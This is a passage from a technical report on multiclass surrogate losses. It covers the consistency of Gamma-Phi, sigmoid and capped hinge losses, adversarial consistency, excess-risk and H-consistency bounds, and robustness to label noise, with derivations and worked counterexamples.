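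Since this minimum is at finite activations, the derivatives with respect to a_x and a_y are both zero there. When we subtract the second from the first, the terms for all other labels cancel because of the tie, leaving (η_x − η_y) times the derivative of γ times a sum of slopes of φ that contains 2φ′(0). This product must be zero. The derivative of γ is positive and the sum is negative, so η_x = η_y, which contradicts the assumption that x is more probable.

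The requirement that γ be unbounded excludes every bounded loss built from the softmax probability p_y, including generalised cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. It also excludes the Savage loss, whose γ(x) = (x/(1 + x))² never exceeds 1. When γ is bounded, the inner sum for a probable class can go to infinity while the loss stays finite, so the first step of the proof fails. The compactness argument avoids this problem, but it does not apply to most choices of φ, because the resulting loss is not a function of softmax probabilities that extends continuously to the boundary.

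### The multiclass sigmoid loss

One new case that the theorem covers is the multiclass sigmoid loss, with γ(x) = x and φ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(t)):

L_y(a) = Σ_{j≠y} 1 / (1 + exp(a_y − a_j)).

Each term lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when class j scores far above the true class, so the loss smoothly approximates the number of classes that score higher than the true class. The loss never exceeds k − 1 and isn't constant, so it can't be convex.

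For this loss one can also check calibration by hand. Since φ(t) + φ(−t) = 1, the conditional risk splits into one term for each pair of classes. If x is the more probable of the two, the term is

η_y + (η_x − η_y) φ(a_x − a_y).

The pair's risk is never below η_y, and it approaches η_y as x's lead over y grows. Spreading out the activations in the order of the class probabilities brings every pair's risk close to its lower bound at once. If the model ranks y first, or tied for first, φ(a_x − a_y) is at least 1/2, so the excess risk is at least (η_x − η_y)/2, which is positive at every posterior, including those on the boundary.

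At η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the floors sum to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. Activations (10, 5, 0) have a conditional risk of 0.702, while any activations that rank class 2 first have a conditional risk of at least 0.8. The minimum is at infinity and gives the full ranking of the classes, which is more than the mean absolute error gives. However, the minimum does not determine the probabilities, because the posterior (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) has the same ranking and limit.

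### Why γ needs a positive slope everywhere

As Wang and Scott report it, *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* conjectured a weaker condition, under which γ need only be strictly increasing. A strictly increasing function can have slope zero at a single point, as x³ does at 0, and Wang and Scott found that one such point is enough to destroy consistency. Their counterexample uses φ(t) = exp(−t) and

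γ(x) = 1 − (x − 1)² for x < 1,
γ(x) = 1 + 2(x − 1)² for x ≥ 1.

This γ is strictly increasing, but its derivative is zero at x = 1, the value of the inner sum when two classes tie and the others contribute nothing.

Take two classes with probabilities r and 1 − r, where r is at least 1/2. A tie has conditional risk γ(1) = 1. If class 1 leads by t > 0, write u = exp(t). The inner sum is 1/u when class 1 is the true class and u when class 2 is, so the conditional risk is

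r γ(1/u) + (1 − r) γ(u) = 1 + (u − 1)² [ 2(1 − r) − r/u² ].

Since u > 1, r/u² is less than r, so the bracket is positive for every lead when r ≤ 2(1 − r), which means r ≤ 2/3. A lead for class 2 is even worse, because the bracket becomes 2r − (1 − r)/u², which is positive for any r ≥ 1/2. So when the top probability is above 1/2 and at most 2/3, the only minimiser is a tie.

This happens because γ is asymmetric around its flat point. Near a tie, a small lead changes the losses only to second order, and the loss on the trailing label rises twice as steeply as the loss on the leading label falls. At r = 0.6, a lead of 0.1 for class 1 has conditional risk 1.003, and the same lead for class 2 has 1.010. A lead for class 1 lowers the conditional risk only when class 1 is more than twice as probable as class 2. At r = 0.8, the best lead is about 0.23, with conditional risk 0.993.

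With three classes, the loss is not calibrated at posteriors such as (0.6, 0.4, 0). The activations (0, 1/n, −n) rank class 2 first for every n, yet their conditional risk approaches the infimum, which is 1.

The criterion for losses that depend only on p_y shows the same flaw. In terms of the softmax probability, this loss is ℓ(p) = γ((1 − p)/p), whose slope is zero at exactly p = 1/2. With three classes, if two tie for first place at 1/2, the third has softmax probability zero. If the third class has positive posterior probability, its loss is infinite, so the tie cannot be the minimum. The loss is therefore calibrated at every interior posterior and fails only on the boundary.

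### Capping the hinge

A non-convex modification can make an inconsistent convex loss consistent. The Crammer–Singer hinge is inconsistent because tied scores minimize its expected loss when no class has a majority. Capping the loss reduces the penalty for scoring one class above the others. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, proposed truncating the hinge as one of two ways to make inconsistent extensions consistent. Wu and Liu (2007), in *Robust truncated hinge loss support vector machines*, were also concerned that outliers in the training data can strongly affect a support vector machine, the classifier that the hinge defines.

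Let m_y be the activation of the true class minus that of its strongest rival. The capped loss is

L_y(a) = min(B, max(0, 1 − m_y)),

where B is the cap. Take B = 1 and η = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). A tie still has conditional risk 1. With activations (1, 0, 0), the loss is 0 if class 1 is the true class and 1 otherwise, so the risk is 0.6, compared with 1.2 without the cap.

How high the cap may go depends on the number of classes, and a short calculation gives the limit. Suppose there are at least three classes, B is between 1 and 2, and class c leads all the others by m. The risk is then

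η_c max(0, 1 − m) + (1 − η_c) min(B, 1 + m).

If η_c is below one half, this first rises with m, until the cap takes effect at m = B − 1, and then falls until m = 1, where it equals (1 − η_c)B. The lowest risk is therefore the smaller of 1, at the tie, and (1 − η_c)B, at a lead of 1 or more. Lowering some of the other activations further never reduces it. For the most probable class to win, (1 − max η_i)B must be below 1. The largest probability can be arbitrarily close to 1/k without all the classes being equal, so the condition holds at every such posterior exactly when

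B ≤ k/(k − 1).

For three classes, the capped hinge is consistent only if its cap B is at most 1.5. With B = 1.6 and η = (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), the expected loss rises as class 1's lead grows, then falls again, but only to 1.04. A tie has a lower expected loss, 1, so consistency fails. The limit on B is 1.11 for 10 classes and 1.001 for 1,000 classes. With many classes, a consistent capped hinge therefore barely increases once another class outscores the true class.

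Wu and Liu, in *Adaptively Weighted Large Margin Classifiers*, write the capped hinge as the difference of two hinges, max(0, 1 − m) − max(0, s − m), which puts the cap at 1 − s. They warn that the choice of s is important, especially with more than two classes. In this notation the limit is s = −1/(k − 1). Zhang, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Robust multicategory support vector machines using difference convex algorithm*, report that this value worked well in their experiments, although their losses measure margins differently. They rule out positive s because it would give some correct predictions the same loss as wrong ones. This also happens with the Crammer–Singer form when s is positive and below 1, but that loss is still consistent.

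Within the permitted range, the expected loss reaches its minimum whenever the score of a most probable class exceeds every other score by at least 1. As with the mean absolute error, the class probabilities can't be recovered from the minimizing scores.

### When an adversary can change the input

No convex loss is consistent in the adversarial setting. Here, an adversary who knows the label and the classifier can move each input by up to ε before it is classified, for instance by imperceptibly altering the pixels of a photograph. The adversarial error rate is the probability that some permitted change causes a wrong prediction. Adversarial training minimises the matching surrogate risk, in which each example contributes the largest loss the adversary can cause. A loss is adversarially consistent if, for every distribution, driving this surrogate risk to its infimum also drives the adversarial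 error rate to its infimum.

The known results concern two classes. The model outputs one score f(x), whose sign decides the class. The loss is φ(f(x)) for the first class and φ(−f(x)) for the second, where φ is continuous, never increases and tends to zero. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that such a loss, convex or not, is consistent in the ordinary sense exactly when the lowest conditional risk is below φ(0), the risk of a score of zero, at every class probability other than one half. The two-class form of Wang and Scott's counterexample is inconsistent because, at a class probability of 0.6, no score has a lower conditional risk than a score of zero.

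Adversarial consistency requires the same inequality at one half:

inf over t of ½(φ(t) + φ(−t)) < φ(0).

Frank credits this necessary and sufficient condition to earlier work with Niles-Weed. No convex loss satisfies it, because for a convex φ the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) is never below φ(0).

Frank describes an example of this failure. Let both classes be equally common and spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε. Nothing distinguishes the classes, so always predicting the same class is optimal, with an adversarial error rate of 0.5. Let f_n be 1/n everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is −1/n. The adversary can move any input in the ball to the centre or to a point off the centre, so every example can be misclassified and the adversarial error rate is 1. The surrogate risk of f_n is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0). For a convex loss, φ(0) is the lowest possible risk,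 because even without an adversary the average loss at these inputs is at least φ(0). The surrogate risk therefore approaches its minimum while the adversarial error rate stays at twice its minimum.

In ordinary classification this does not matter, because either prediction is optimal at an input where both classes are equally probable. But an adversary can move an input to a neighbouring one, so a model that changes its prediction between them is wrong on both classes. Minimizing a convex loss does not discourage such changes when the scores are near zero.

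The shifted sigmoid does. It is

φ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − τ)), with τ > 0.

At τ = 1, φ(0) is 0.731, while a large score of either sign has an average loss close to 0.5. In the example above, the surrogate risk of f_n approaches 0.731, but a constant score of 10 has a surrogate risk of 0.500, so f_n no longer approaches the minimum. The shift is essential because with τ = 0, φ(t) and φ(−t) always average exactly 0.5, which is also φ(0), and the surrogate risk of f_n does approach the minimum. The ordinary sigmoid is therefore not adversarially consistent, even though it is consistent and non-convex.

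The capped hinge with B = 1 also meets the condition, because a lead of 1 has an average loss of 0.5 and a tie has a loss of 1. A reweighted hinge from Wu and Liu's work on adaptive weights meets it too. This loss equals 1 for every wrong prediction and falls from 1 to 0 as the margin of a correct prediction increases.

Convex losses can still be consistent on some problems with an adversary. The ball is an unusual distribution, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) covers others. It shows that if the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. For two equally common classes on a line, with normal distributions of equal variance, uniqueness holds when ε is less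 than half the distance between the means. With a larger ε, always predicting one class does better than a threshold halfway between the means, and by symmetry both constant predictions do equally well, so uniqueness fails. If the distributions instead share a mean and differ in variance, uniqueness holds for every ε. For general distributions, it is not yet known when the best classifier is unique.

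### The losses compared

With three or more classes, both convex and non-convex losses can be consistent or inconsistent for the ordinary error rate. All the losses listed use a softmax link except the bi-tempered loss, and the last column refers to recovery from the minimiser.

| Loss | Convex in the activations | Bayes-risk consistent | Where the conditional risk is lowest | Posterior recoverable |
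|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | yes | yes | p = η | yes |
| Squared error | no | yes | p = η | yes |
| Bi-tempered, 0 ≤ t1 < 1 < t2 | no | yes | p = η | yes |
| Generalised cross-entropy, 0 < q < 1 | no | yes | p_i proportional to η_i^(1/(1−q)) | yes |
| Mean absolute error | no | yes | all probability on the top class | no |
| Multiclass Savage | no | yes (derived above) | p_i = max(0, 1 − μ/η_i) | only if every p_i > 0 |
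| Multiclass sigmoid | no | yes | at infinity, classes in order of probability | no, only the ranking |
| Wang and Scott's counterexample | no | no | a tie at (r, 1 − r, 0) for 1/2 < r ≤ 2/3 | no |
| Crammer–Singer hinge | yes | no | a tie if every class is below 1/2 | no |
| Capped hinge, 1 ≤ B ≤ k/(k − 1) | no | yes | top class leads by at least 1 | no |
| Capped hinge, k/(k − 1) < B < 2 | no | no | a tie if the classes are nearly equal | no |

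## How fast the error rate falls, and what changes with a limited model

Consistency does not say how small the surrogate excess must be for the error rate to be acceptable. An excess-risk bound fills this gap with an inequality

R(f) − inf R ≤ Γ(S(f) − inf S)

that holds for every function f and every data distribution. Γ is an increasing function that goes to zero as its argument does, so a loss with such a bound is automatically consistent. The shape of Γ near zero matters most. If Γ(s) is proportional to s, a surrogate excess 100 times smaller lowers the ceiling on the excess error rate 100 times. If Γ(s) is proportional to √s, the ceiling falls only 10 times.

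When Γ is concave, it is enough to prove the inequality for each input separately. The average of Γ's values is at most Γ of the average, so the bound also holds over the whole distribution.

### A bound for the bi-tempered loss

The bound below was derived for this report and is not a published result. The derivation relies mainly on a lemma that Amid and colleagues used to show that their loss is bounded.

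Fix an input, and let x be a most probable class and y the predicted one. The excess error there is η_x − η_y. The tempered softmax preserves order, so p_y ≥ p_x, and therefore

η_x − η_y ≤ (η_x − p_x) + (p_y − η_y) ≤ |η_x − p_x| + |η_y − p_y|.

The excess error is thus at most the total error in two entries of p. For r ≥ 1, let ‖v‖_r = (Σ |v_i|^r)^(1/r) be the r-norm of v. The sum of two non-negative numbers is at most 2^(1−1/r) times their r-norm, so the excess error is at most 2^(1−1/r) ‖η − p‖_r. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2025) uses the same inequality for predicted probabilities in general.

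The lemma of Amid and colleagues concerns the convex function F_t that generates the loss. Its second derivative in a direction v is Σ v_i²/p_i^t. By Hölder's inequality this is at least ‖v‖_r² for r = 2 − t, because the entries of p sum to one. A function that curves upwards at least this much lies above its tangent planes by at least half the squared distance:

D_t1(η, p) ≥ ½ ‖η − p‖_r², with r = 2 − t1.

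The left-hand side is the surrogate excess at this input. Combining the two inequalities and averaging over inputs gives

R(f) − inf R ≤ 2^(1−1/r) √(2 (S(f) − inf S)).

| t1 | Factor 2^(1−1/r) | Ceiling on the excess error rate at a surrogate excess of 0.005 | Surrogate excess that guarantees 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.000025 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 0.000031 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.000040 |
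| approaching 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.000050 |

The upper bound is close to the actual excess error in the running example. At η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the prediction that chooses class 2 with the smallest surrogate excess is p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and its excess error is 0.2. Its surrogate excess is 0.010 at t1 = 0, which gives a bound of 0.20, and 0.025 as t1 approaches 1, which gives a bound of 0.22. Because the same prediction has a larger surrogate excess at high t1, the table does not show that a high t1 is better.

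The second temperature, t2, does not appear in the bound, because it affects only the link. So the loss's non-convexity in the activations does not weaken the bound, although t2 may well affect how easily training reaches a small surrogate excess. The bound also holds when some classes have probability zero, which gives a second proof that the loss is consistent at those posteriors.

### Where the square root comes from

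The square root arises because a smooth loss is flat near its minimum. Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. Predicting the less likely class gives an excess error of 0.02, but scoring the two classes equally gives an excess log loss of only 0.0002. In general, if the probabilities differ by t, the excess error is t and the excess log loss is about t²/2. Therefore, no bound for the log loss that holds for all distributions can improve on the square-root rate.

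The worst cases are near-ties. Suppose instead that any class less probable than the top one is less probable by at least 0.2. Any mistake at an input then has an excess error of at least 0.2, and the bound for t1 = 0 implies a linear bound, in which the excess error rate is at most 20 times the surrogate excess. For a surrogate excess of 0.0005, the linear bound is 0.01, compared with 0.045 from the square-root bound.

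*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that the square root is the exact rate for large families of losses. For two classes, the result covers convex, twice continuously differentiable functions of the margin with negative slope and positive curvature at zero. For more classes, one theorem covers losses ℓ(p_y) with softmax, where ℓ is convex in p, twice continuously differentiable, and has negative slope and positive curvature throughout (0, 1/2]. In both cases, when t is small, the smallest surrogate excess compatible with an excess error of t lies between two positive multiples of t².

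A loss can be convex in p without being convex in the activations, so the second theorem includes non-convex losses. It covers (1 − p_y)² and generalised cross-entropy for q < 1, which has the same rate as the log loss. A published theorem therefore answers Wang and Scott's question about the multiclass Savage loss, and the answer matches the earlier derivation.

For proper losses, Bao and Takatsu instead study the distance between p and η. Define the midpoint gap of the convex function −V for two probability vectors as the average of its values at the two vectors minus its value at their midpoint, and let ω(r) be the smallest such gap over pairs at least r apart. They prove that ω(‖η − p‖) is at most half the surrogate excess, and that this bound implies p converges to η as the surrogate excess goes to zero exactly when the loss is strictly proper.

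They then show that no bound of this kind can shrink faster than the square root of the surrogate excess. The theorem assumes that −V is continuous and strictly convex. It also assumes that the ratio ω(r)/r² either stays above a positive constant or is continuous for small r and converges as r goes to zero. The intuition is that a convex function has second derivatives at almost every point, and near such a point its midpoint gap is at most of order r².

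This limit applies to the recovery of class probabilities, not to the error rate, for which some losses achieve a linear rate.

### Losses with a linear rate

With two classes, a classifier's excess error rate is no larger than its excess risk under the ordinary hinge loss. Three of the bounded, non-convex losses discussed above also have linear bounds, for any number of classes, and the proofs are short.

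For the mean absolute error, 1 − p_y, the surrogate excess at an input is Σ p_i (max η − η_i). The predicted class has the largest entry of p, which is at least 1/k, so the surrogate excess is at least 1/k times the excess error. Hence

R(f) − inf R ≤ k (S(f) − inf S).

The same factor follows from a formula that Mao and colleagues quote for losses of the form ℓ(p_y). It cannot be improved, because p can be almost uniform while the predicted class is less probable than the others, which are all equally probable. With 1,000 classes, this bound is lower than the log loss's √(2s) only when the surrogate excess s is below 0.000002. A loss with a better rate can therefore have a worse guarantee at any excess that training is likely to reach.

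For the other two losses, the factor does not depend on k. For the multiclass sigmoid loss, the factor is 2 because, by the earlier calculation, choosing y over a more probable x leaves a surrogate excess of at least (η_x − η_y)/2. For the hinge capped at 1, the conditional risk when class c leads by m is 1 − η_c min(m, 1), and its infimum is 1 − max η. The surrogate excess is therefore at least the excess error, so the factor is 1.

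Can a loss be convex, smooth and linear in rate at once? Smoothness speeds up gradient methods, and several researchers had suggested that it must cost the linear rate. For two classes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give a simple construction that has all three properties. Start from twice the log loss, 2 ln(1 + exp(−m)), which has slope −1 at m = 0. Cut the curve there, move the two halves apart, and join them with a straight segment of slope −1 between m = −1 and m = 1:

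- φ(m) = 2 ln(1 + exp(1 − m)) for m > 1
- φ(m) = 1 − m + 2 ln 2 for −1 ≤ m ≤ 1
- φ(m) = 2 + 2 ln(1 + exp(−1 − m)) for m < −1

The slopes match at the joins, so φ is convex and has a continuous derivative. If the class probabilities differ by t, moving from a tie to a lead of 1 for the more probable class lowers the conditional surrogate risk by t. By convexity, a lead for the wrong class never has lower risk than a tie. A mistake therefore has a surrogate excess of at least t, which is its excess error. The square-root theorem does not apply here because it requires positive curvature at zero, where φ is straight. If the straight segment runs from −τ to τ, the excess error is at most 1/τ times the surrogate excess, so the guarantee weakens as the segment shrinks.

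For more classes, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses via Convolutional Fenchel–Young Losses*, add the Bayes error 1 − max η_i to the entropy that generates a loss. Starting from the Shannon entropy, they obtain

L_y(a) = min over π of ln Σ_i exp(a_i + 1 − π_i) − a_y,

where π ranges over the probability simplex. The best π is the point of the simplex nearest to a, and one can find it by sorting the activations. The added term puts kinks in the entropy where classes tie. Convex duality turns those kinks into straight stretches of the loss, which therefore stays smooth. With two classes, the result is exactly half of φ.

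The surrogate excess splits into two non-negative parts. One is the KL divergence between η and softmax(a + 1 − π). The other is Σ π_i (max η − η_i), which has the same form as the excess of the mean absolute error with π in place of p. The class with the largest activation also has the largest π_i, so the excess error is again at most k times the surrogate excess. Cao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any task with finitely many predictions and labels, where the factor is the number of possible predictions. For the loss to be smooth, the base function must be strongly convex, as the negative Shannon entropy is.

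Minimizing their loss also gives the class probabilities η when all of them are positive, because softmax(a + 1 − π) equals η at the minimum. Earlier work had conjectured that no loss could have both this property and a linear bound. The limit found by Bao and Takatsu still holds, because the KL part controls the error in the probabilities only through a square root.

Mohri and Zhong also state a linear bound with factor 1 for k classes, using the sum of φ(a_y − a_j) over the rivals j. In the proof, they claim that one activation vector can give every pair of classes its optimal margin, but this is generally false. The optimal margin for a pair with η_x > η_y is 1 + ln(η_x/η_y). With three classes in decreasing order of probability, the optimal margins between neighbours therefore sum to 1 more than the optimal margin between the first and last, whereas for any single activation vector the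 two must be equal.

An original counterexample shows that the bound itself also fails. For η = (0.41, 0.39, 0.20), the conditional risk has its minimum, 4.2340, at activations of about (1.79, 1.59, 0), where the gradient is zero. At about (1.69, 1.69, 0), where the first two classes tie, the risk is 4.2367. Raising the second activation slightly from there makes the model choose class 2, which gives an excess error of 0.02. The surrogate excess is only about 0.0027, but the stated bound would require at least 0.02. For posteriors (0.4 + t/2, 0.4 − t/2, 0.2), the surrogate excess of a tie is about 6.7t² for small t, so the excess error from choosing class 2, which is t, is again roughly proportional to the square root of the surrogate excess. The loss is still consistent, by Wang and Scott's theorem on Gamma-Phi losses.

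### When one parameter affects every input

All these bounds allow f to be any function. With a limited model, fitting some inputs better can mean fitting others worse, and the trade-off that minimises the surrogate may give a poor error rate.

Suppose 80% of inputs are at x = 1 and 20% are at x = −5, and all of them belong to class 1. The model has one parameter, w, and gives class 1 a lead of wx. For any positive w, the model is right on 80% of inputs, which is the best it can do. But the average log loss is lowest at w ≈ −0.07, where the model is wrong on 80% of inputs. Near w = 0, a small increase in w changes the lead at x = −5 five times as much as at x = 1, which outweighs there being fewer inputs at x = −5. The example has no label noise, unlimited data and a convex training problem solved exactly. Although the log loss is consistent, minimising it here gives four times the lowest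 error rate this model can achieve.

Long and Servedio (2013) used failures of this sort to argue against relying on consistency. They found, according to Mao and colleagues, that minimising a consistent loss can leave a constant error rate in cases where minimising an inconsistent one brings the error towards zero. They proposed instead a requirement called realisable H-consistency, under which minimising the surrogate over a class of models H must drive the error rate to zero if some model in H makes no errors. Zhong reports that in Long and Servedio's experiments, losses with this kind of guarantee could perform significantly better than a consistent loss without it.

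An example shows how both halves of their argument can be true. Let the input take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, and let the class equal the input. With the linear activations a_j = 2jx − j², the correct class always scores at least 1 higher than any other, so the Crammer–Singer hinge is zero. Since the hinge is at least 1 on every mistake, driving it to zero removes all errors here, even though the loss is inconsistent in general.

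The one-vs-all log loss adds up a separate two-class log loss for each class against the rest. It is consistent, because the best activation for class j is ln(η_j/(1 − η_j)), which increases with η_j. But a linear function of x cannot be high at x = 2 and low on both sides. The best linear fit gives class 2 a probability of about 0.12 at x = 2 and class 3 about 0.32, so the model predicts class 3 there. Its error rate is 10%, although some linear model makes no errors.

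Zhang and Agarwal (2020) replied that the problem is the pairing of the loss with the scoring functions. According to Zhong, they designed a class of piecewise linear scoring functions over which minimising such a loss recovers the best linear classifier. In the example, one can replace each activation a_j with its smallest margin over another activation, min over i ≠ j of (a_j − a_i). This score is positive only for the class with the largest activation, so if the linear model is right everywhere, scaling it up brings the one-vs-all loss towards zero. The replacement changes neither the prediction nor the number of parameters.

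The reply is partly convincing, since a loss that works when every function is allowed may need scoring functions designed for it once the model is limited. But realisable H-consistency covers only problems that some model in H solves perfectly. Mao and colleagues object that this rarely holds in practice, and that the guarantee again holds only in the limit.

### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

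They propose bounds that refer to H and hold for every model in it. Let R_H and S_H be the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate risk in H. The minimizability gap of the surrogate is

M_S = S_H − (the average over inputs of the lowest conditional risk that H can reach at that input).

It measures what the compromise between inputs costs, and M_R is the same quantity for the error rate. An H-consistency bound has the form

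R(f) − R_H + M_R ≤ Γ(S(f) − S_H + M_S) for every f in H.

In the one-parameter example, a suitable w can bring the log loss arbitrarily close to zero at either input alone, but its lowest average is 0.690. So M_S = 0.690 and, by the same reasoning, M_R = 0.2. For the log loss, Γ(s) = √(2s), so the bound at the minimiser is 0.8 ≤ 1.17. This is true but useless, since no error rate exceeds 1. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a small surrogate excess within H cannot in general guarantee a small excess error within H, and the gap keeps their bound from implying that it does.

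The theorems above on the square-root rate, and those of Mohri and Zhong, assume that H is complete, meaning that its scores can take any real value at each input. With more than two classes, H must also treat the classes symmetrically. Under these assumptions, the lowest conditional risk H can reach at an input equals the lowest that any function can reach. The terms in S_H then cancel, leaving Γ(S(f) − inf S) on the right, and the left-hand side likewise reduces to R(f) − inf R. For complete classes, an H-consistency bound is therefore an ordinary excess-risk bound written in different terms. Linear models with unrestricted weights and a constant term are complete. The bounds can add something new for classes with restricted scores, such as linear models with bounded weights, for which Zhong derives separate results.

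Mao and colleagues point out that the gaps vanish when H contains all functions, and also in realisable cases, which they consider relevant to large neural networks. The surrogate's gap can stay positive even when some model in H makes no errors. In the four-class example, a perfect linear classifier exists, but the one-vs-all log loss still has a positive gap because linear scores cannot bring that loss close to zero.

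### What a bounded loss can promise a limited model

For the mean absolute error, Γ(s) = ks. A model that minimises this loss within a complete class therefore satisfies R(f) ≤ R_H − M_R + k M_S. In the one-parameter example, M_S and M_R are both 0.2, so the bound on the error rate is 0.4, twice the lowest error rate in the class.

A more direct argument, again an original derivation, gives a factor of 2 for any number of classes. Suppose that H contains cf for every f in H and every c > 0. Linear models have this property, and so do networks whose last layer has unrestricted weights. Suppose also that activations almost never tie for first place. Let b be the smallest loss that a mistake can have. As c grows, let the loss of cf tend to zero on correct predictions and to a finite limit B on mistakes. Two facts follow:

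- S(f) ≥ b R(f) for every f, because the loss is never negative.
- S_H ≤ B R_H, because the surrogate risk of cf tends to B R(f).

Together they give

R(f) ≤ (B/b) R_H + (S(f) − S_H)/b.

| Loss | b | B | B/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Bi-tempered, t1 = 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Bi-tempered, t1 = 0.5 | 0.39 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Bi-tempered, t1 = 0.9 | 0.61 | 10 | 16 |
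| Log loss | 0.69 | unbounded | no finite factor |

No finite factor is possible for the log loss. If 1% of the inputs in the one-parameter example are at x = −200 and the rest are at x = 1, the model that minimises the log loss is wrong on 99% of inputs, while the best model is wrong on 1%. A bounded loss prevents a few extreme inputs from having this effect, but it cannot be convex.

The capped hinge has the strongest guarantee, since its minimiser has the lowest error rate in the class. But finding that minimiser for a linear model is NP-hard, because it means minimising the number of errors. The factor of 2 for the mean absolute error also holds only near the global minimum. In the original one-parameter example, gradient descent on that loss from w = 0 moves to a local minimum near w = −0.2, where the model is still wrong on 80% of inputs.

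## What non-convex losses add when labels are wrong

People usually choose a non-convex loss because it is robust to wrong labels. But for the simplest kind of label noise, a consistent convex loss does as well if the data are unlimited and the model can represent every function.

### Symmetric noise keeps the classes in order

Symmetric noise at rate ν replaces the true label, with probability ν, by one of the other k − 1 classes chosen uniformly. The posterior of the noisy labels is

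η̃_i = (1 − ν) η_i + (1 − η_i) ν/(k − 1) = ν/(k − 1) + (1 − kν/(k − 1)) η_i.

The noise multiplies every class probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the order of the classes stays the same as long as the noise rate ν is below (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of classes. With three classes and ν = 0.3, the posterior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.425, 0.315, 0.26). With ten classes, the order stays the same even at 80% noise. If an input certainly belongs to class 1, that class still gets 20% of the labels, and each of the others gets about 9%.

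Minimising any consistent loss on the noisy labels therefore leads to the Bayes classifier for the clean ones. This holds for both the log loss and the bi-tempered loss. A strictly proper loss recovers η̃ rather than η, but anyone who knows ν can solve the formula above for η.

Any advantage of a robust loss under symmetric noise must therefore come from finite data or from a limited model. Noise makes finite data less informative. In the example, it reduces the lead of class 1 over class 2 from 0.2 to 0.11, so telling them apart by counting labels takes about three times as many. It also reduces the excess log loss of ranking class 2 first from 0.025 to 0.008. A large network can also memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) cites experiments from 2017 in which deep networks easily fitted random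 labels.

### Four examples that mislead a convex loss

The best-known failure of convex losses under noise occurs when the model class is limited. Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, studied boosting algorithms that minimise a convex function φ of the margin over weighted sums of simple classifiers. They assumed that φ never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at 0, and tends to zero for large margins. The log loss satisfies these conditions.

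Their construction has two inputs, x1 and x2, and four examples, all from the same class:

- one "large margin" example at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ)

The model gives the correct class a lead of w1 x1 + w2 x2. With w = (1, 0) it classifies all four examples correctly. Long and Servedio prove that for every such φ and every noise rate between 0 and one half, some γ below 1/6 makes the minimiser of the noisy risk misclassify both penalizers, so its error rate on the clean labels is 50%. They also rotate the examples so that the first boosting step reaches this minimiser and the algorithm stays there.

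For example, with the log loss, 10% noise and γ = 0.02, the noisy risk is lowest at about w = (2.45, 9.27). There the large-margin example has a lead of 2.45, the puller 0.98, and each penalizer −0.14. The average noisy log loss at this point is 0.561. Holding w2 at zero gives a perfect classifier, but the average is then at least 0.587.

The large-margin example causes this. Its label is flipped one time in ten, and the loss on the flipped copy keeps increasing as w1 grows, so w1 stays small. The other three examples then have tiny margins unless w2 contributes. A positive w2 helps the puller more than it hurts the two penalizers, because the puller's second coordinate is five times as large as theirs in magnitude.

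The result depends on the linear model. If the lead could take any value at each input, a lead of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 everywhere would minimize the log loss, and every prediction would be right. Long and Servedio also note that, with all measurable functions available, it would be possible to keep the loss on every error small. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the class of linear separators rather than to losses or algorithms. That conclusion is too strong, because changing the loss while keeping the linear model can also remove the failure, as the next derivation shows.

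The distribution is also contrived, with γ chosen to suit both the loss and the noise rate. To see whether convex boosters also fail on less contrived data, Long and Servedio generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 binary features and flipped 10% of the labels. Before the flips, a majority vote over the features classifies every example correctly. After 100 rounds, three convex boosters had average training errors of 27%, 30% and 33%. In the journal version, Long and Servedio (2010) show that the theoretical failure persists with early stopping or a limit on the total size of the weights. Their theorem does not cover boosters with a non-convex φ, but this doesn't prove those boosters succeed.

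### Losses that sum to a constant

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a condition under which symmetric noise doesn't move the minimiser, even when the model is limited. Suppose that the losses for the k possible labels always add up to the same constant:

L_1(a) + … + L_k(a) = C for every activation vector a.

Researchers call such a loss symmetric. An example keeps its true label with probability 1 − ν and gets each other label with probability ν/(k − 1). The losses for the other labels sum to C minus the loss for the true label, so the noisy risk of any model f is

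(1 − ν) S(f) + (ν/(k − 1)) (C − S(f)) = νC/(k − 1) + (1 − kν/(k − 1)) S(f).

This is the clean risk S(f), multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The noisy and clean risks therefore rank all models in the same order and have the same minimisers within any model class. The argument holds for any data distribution.

The mean absolute error, 1 − p_y, qualifies because the predicted probabilities sum to one, so the losses over the k labels sum to C = k − 1. On Long and Servedio's four examples with 10% noise, its noisy risk is 0.1 plus 0.8 times its clean risk. Scaling up w = (1, 0) brings the noisy risk towards its infimum of 0.1, while the minimiser of the log loss has a noisy mean absolute error of 0.38. Minimising the mean absolute error with the same linear model therefore gives a perfect classifier.

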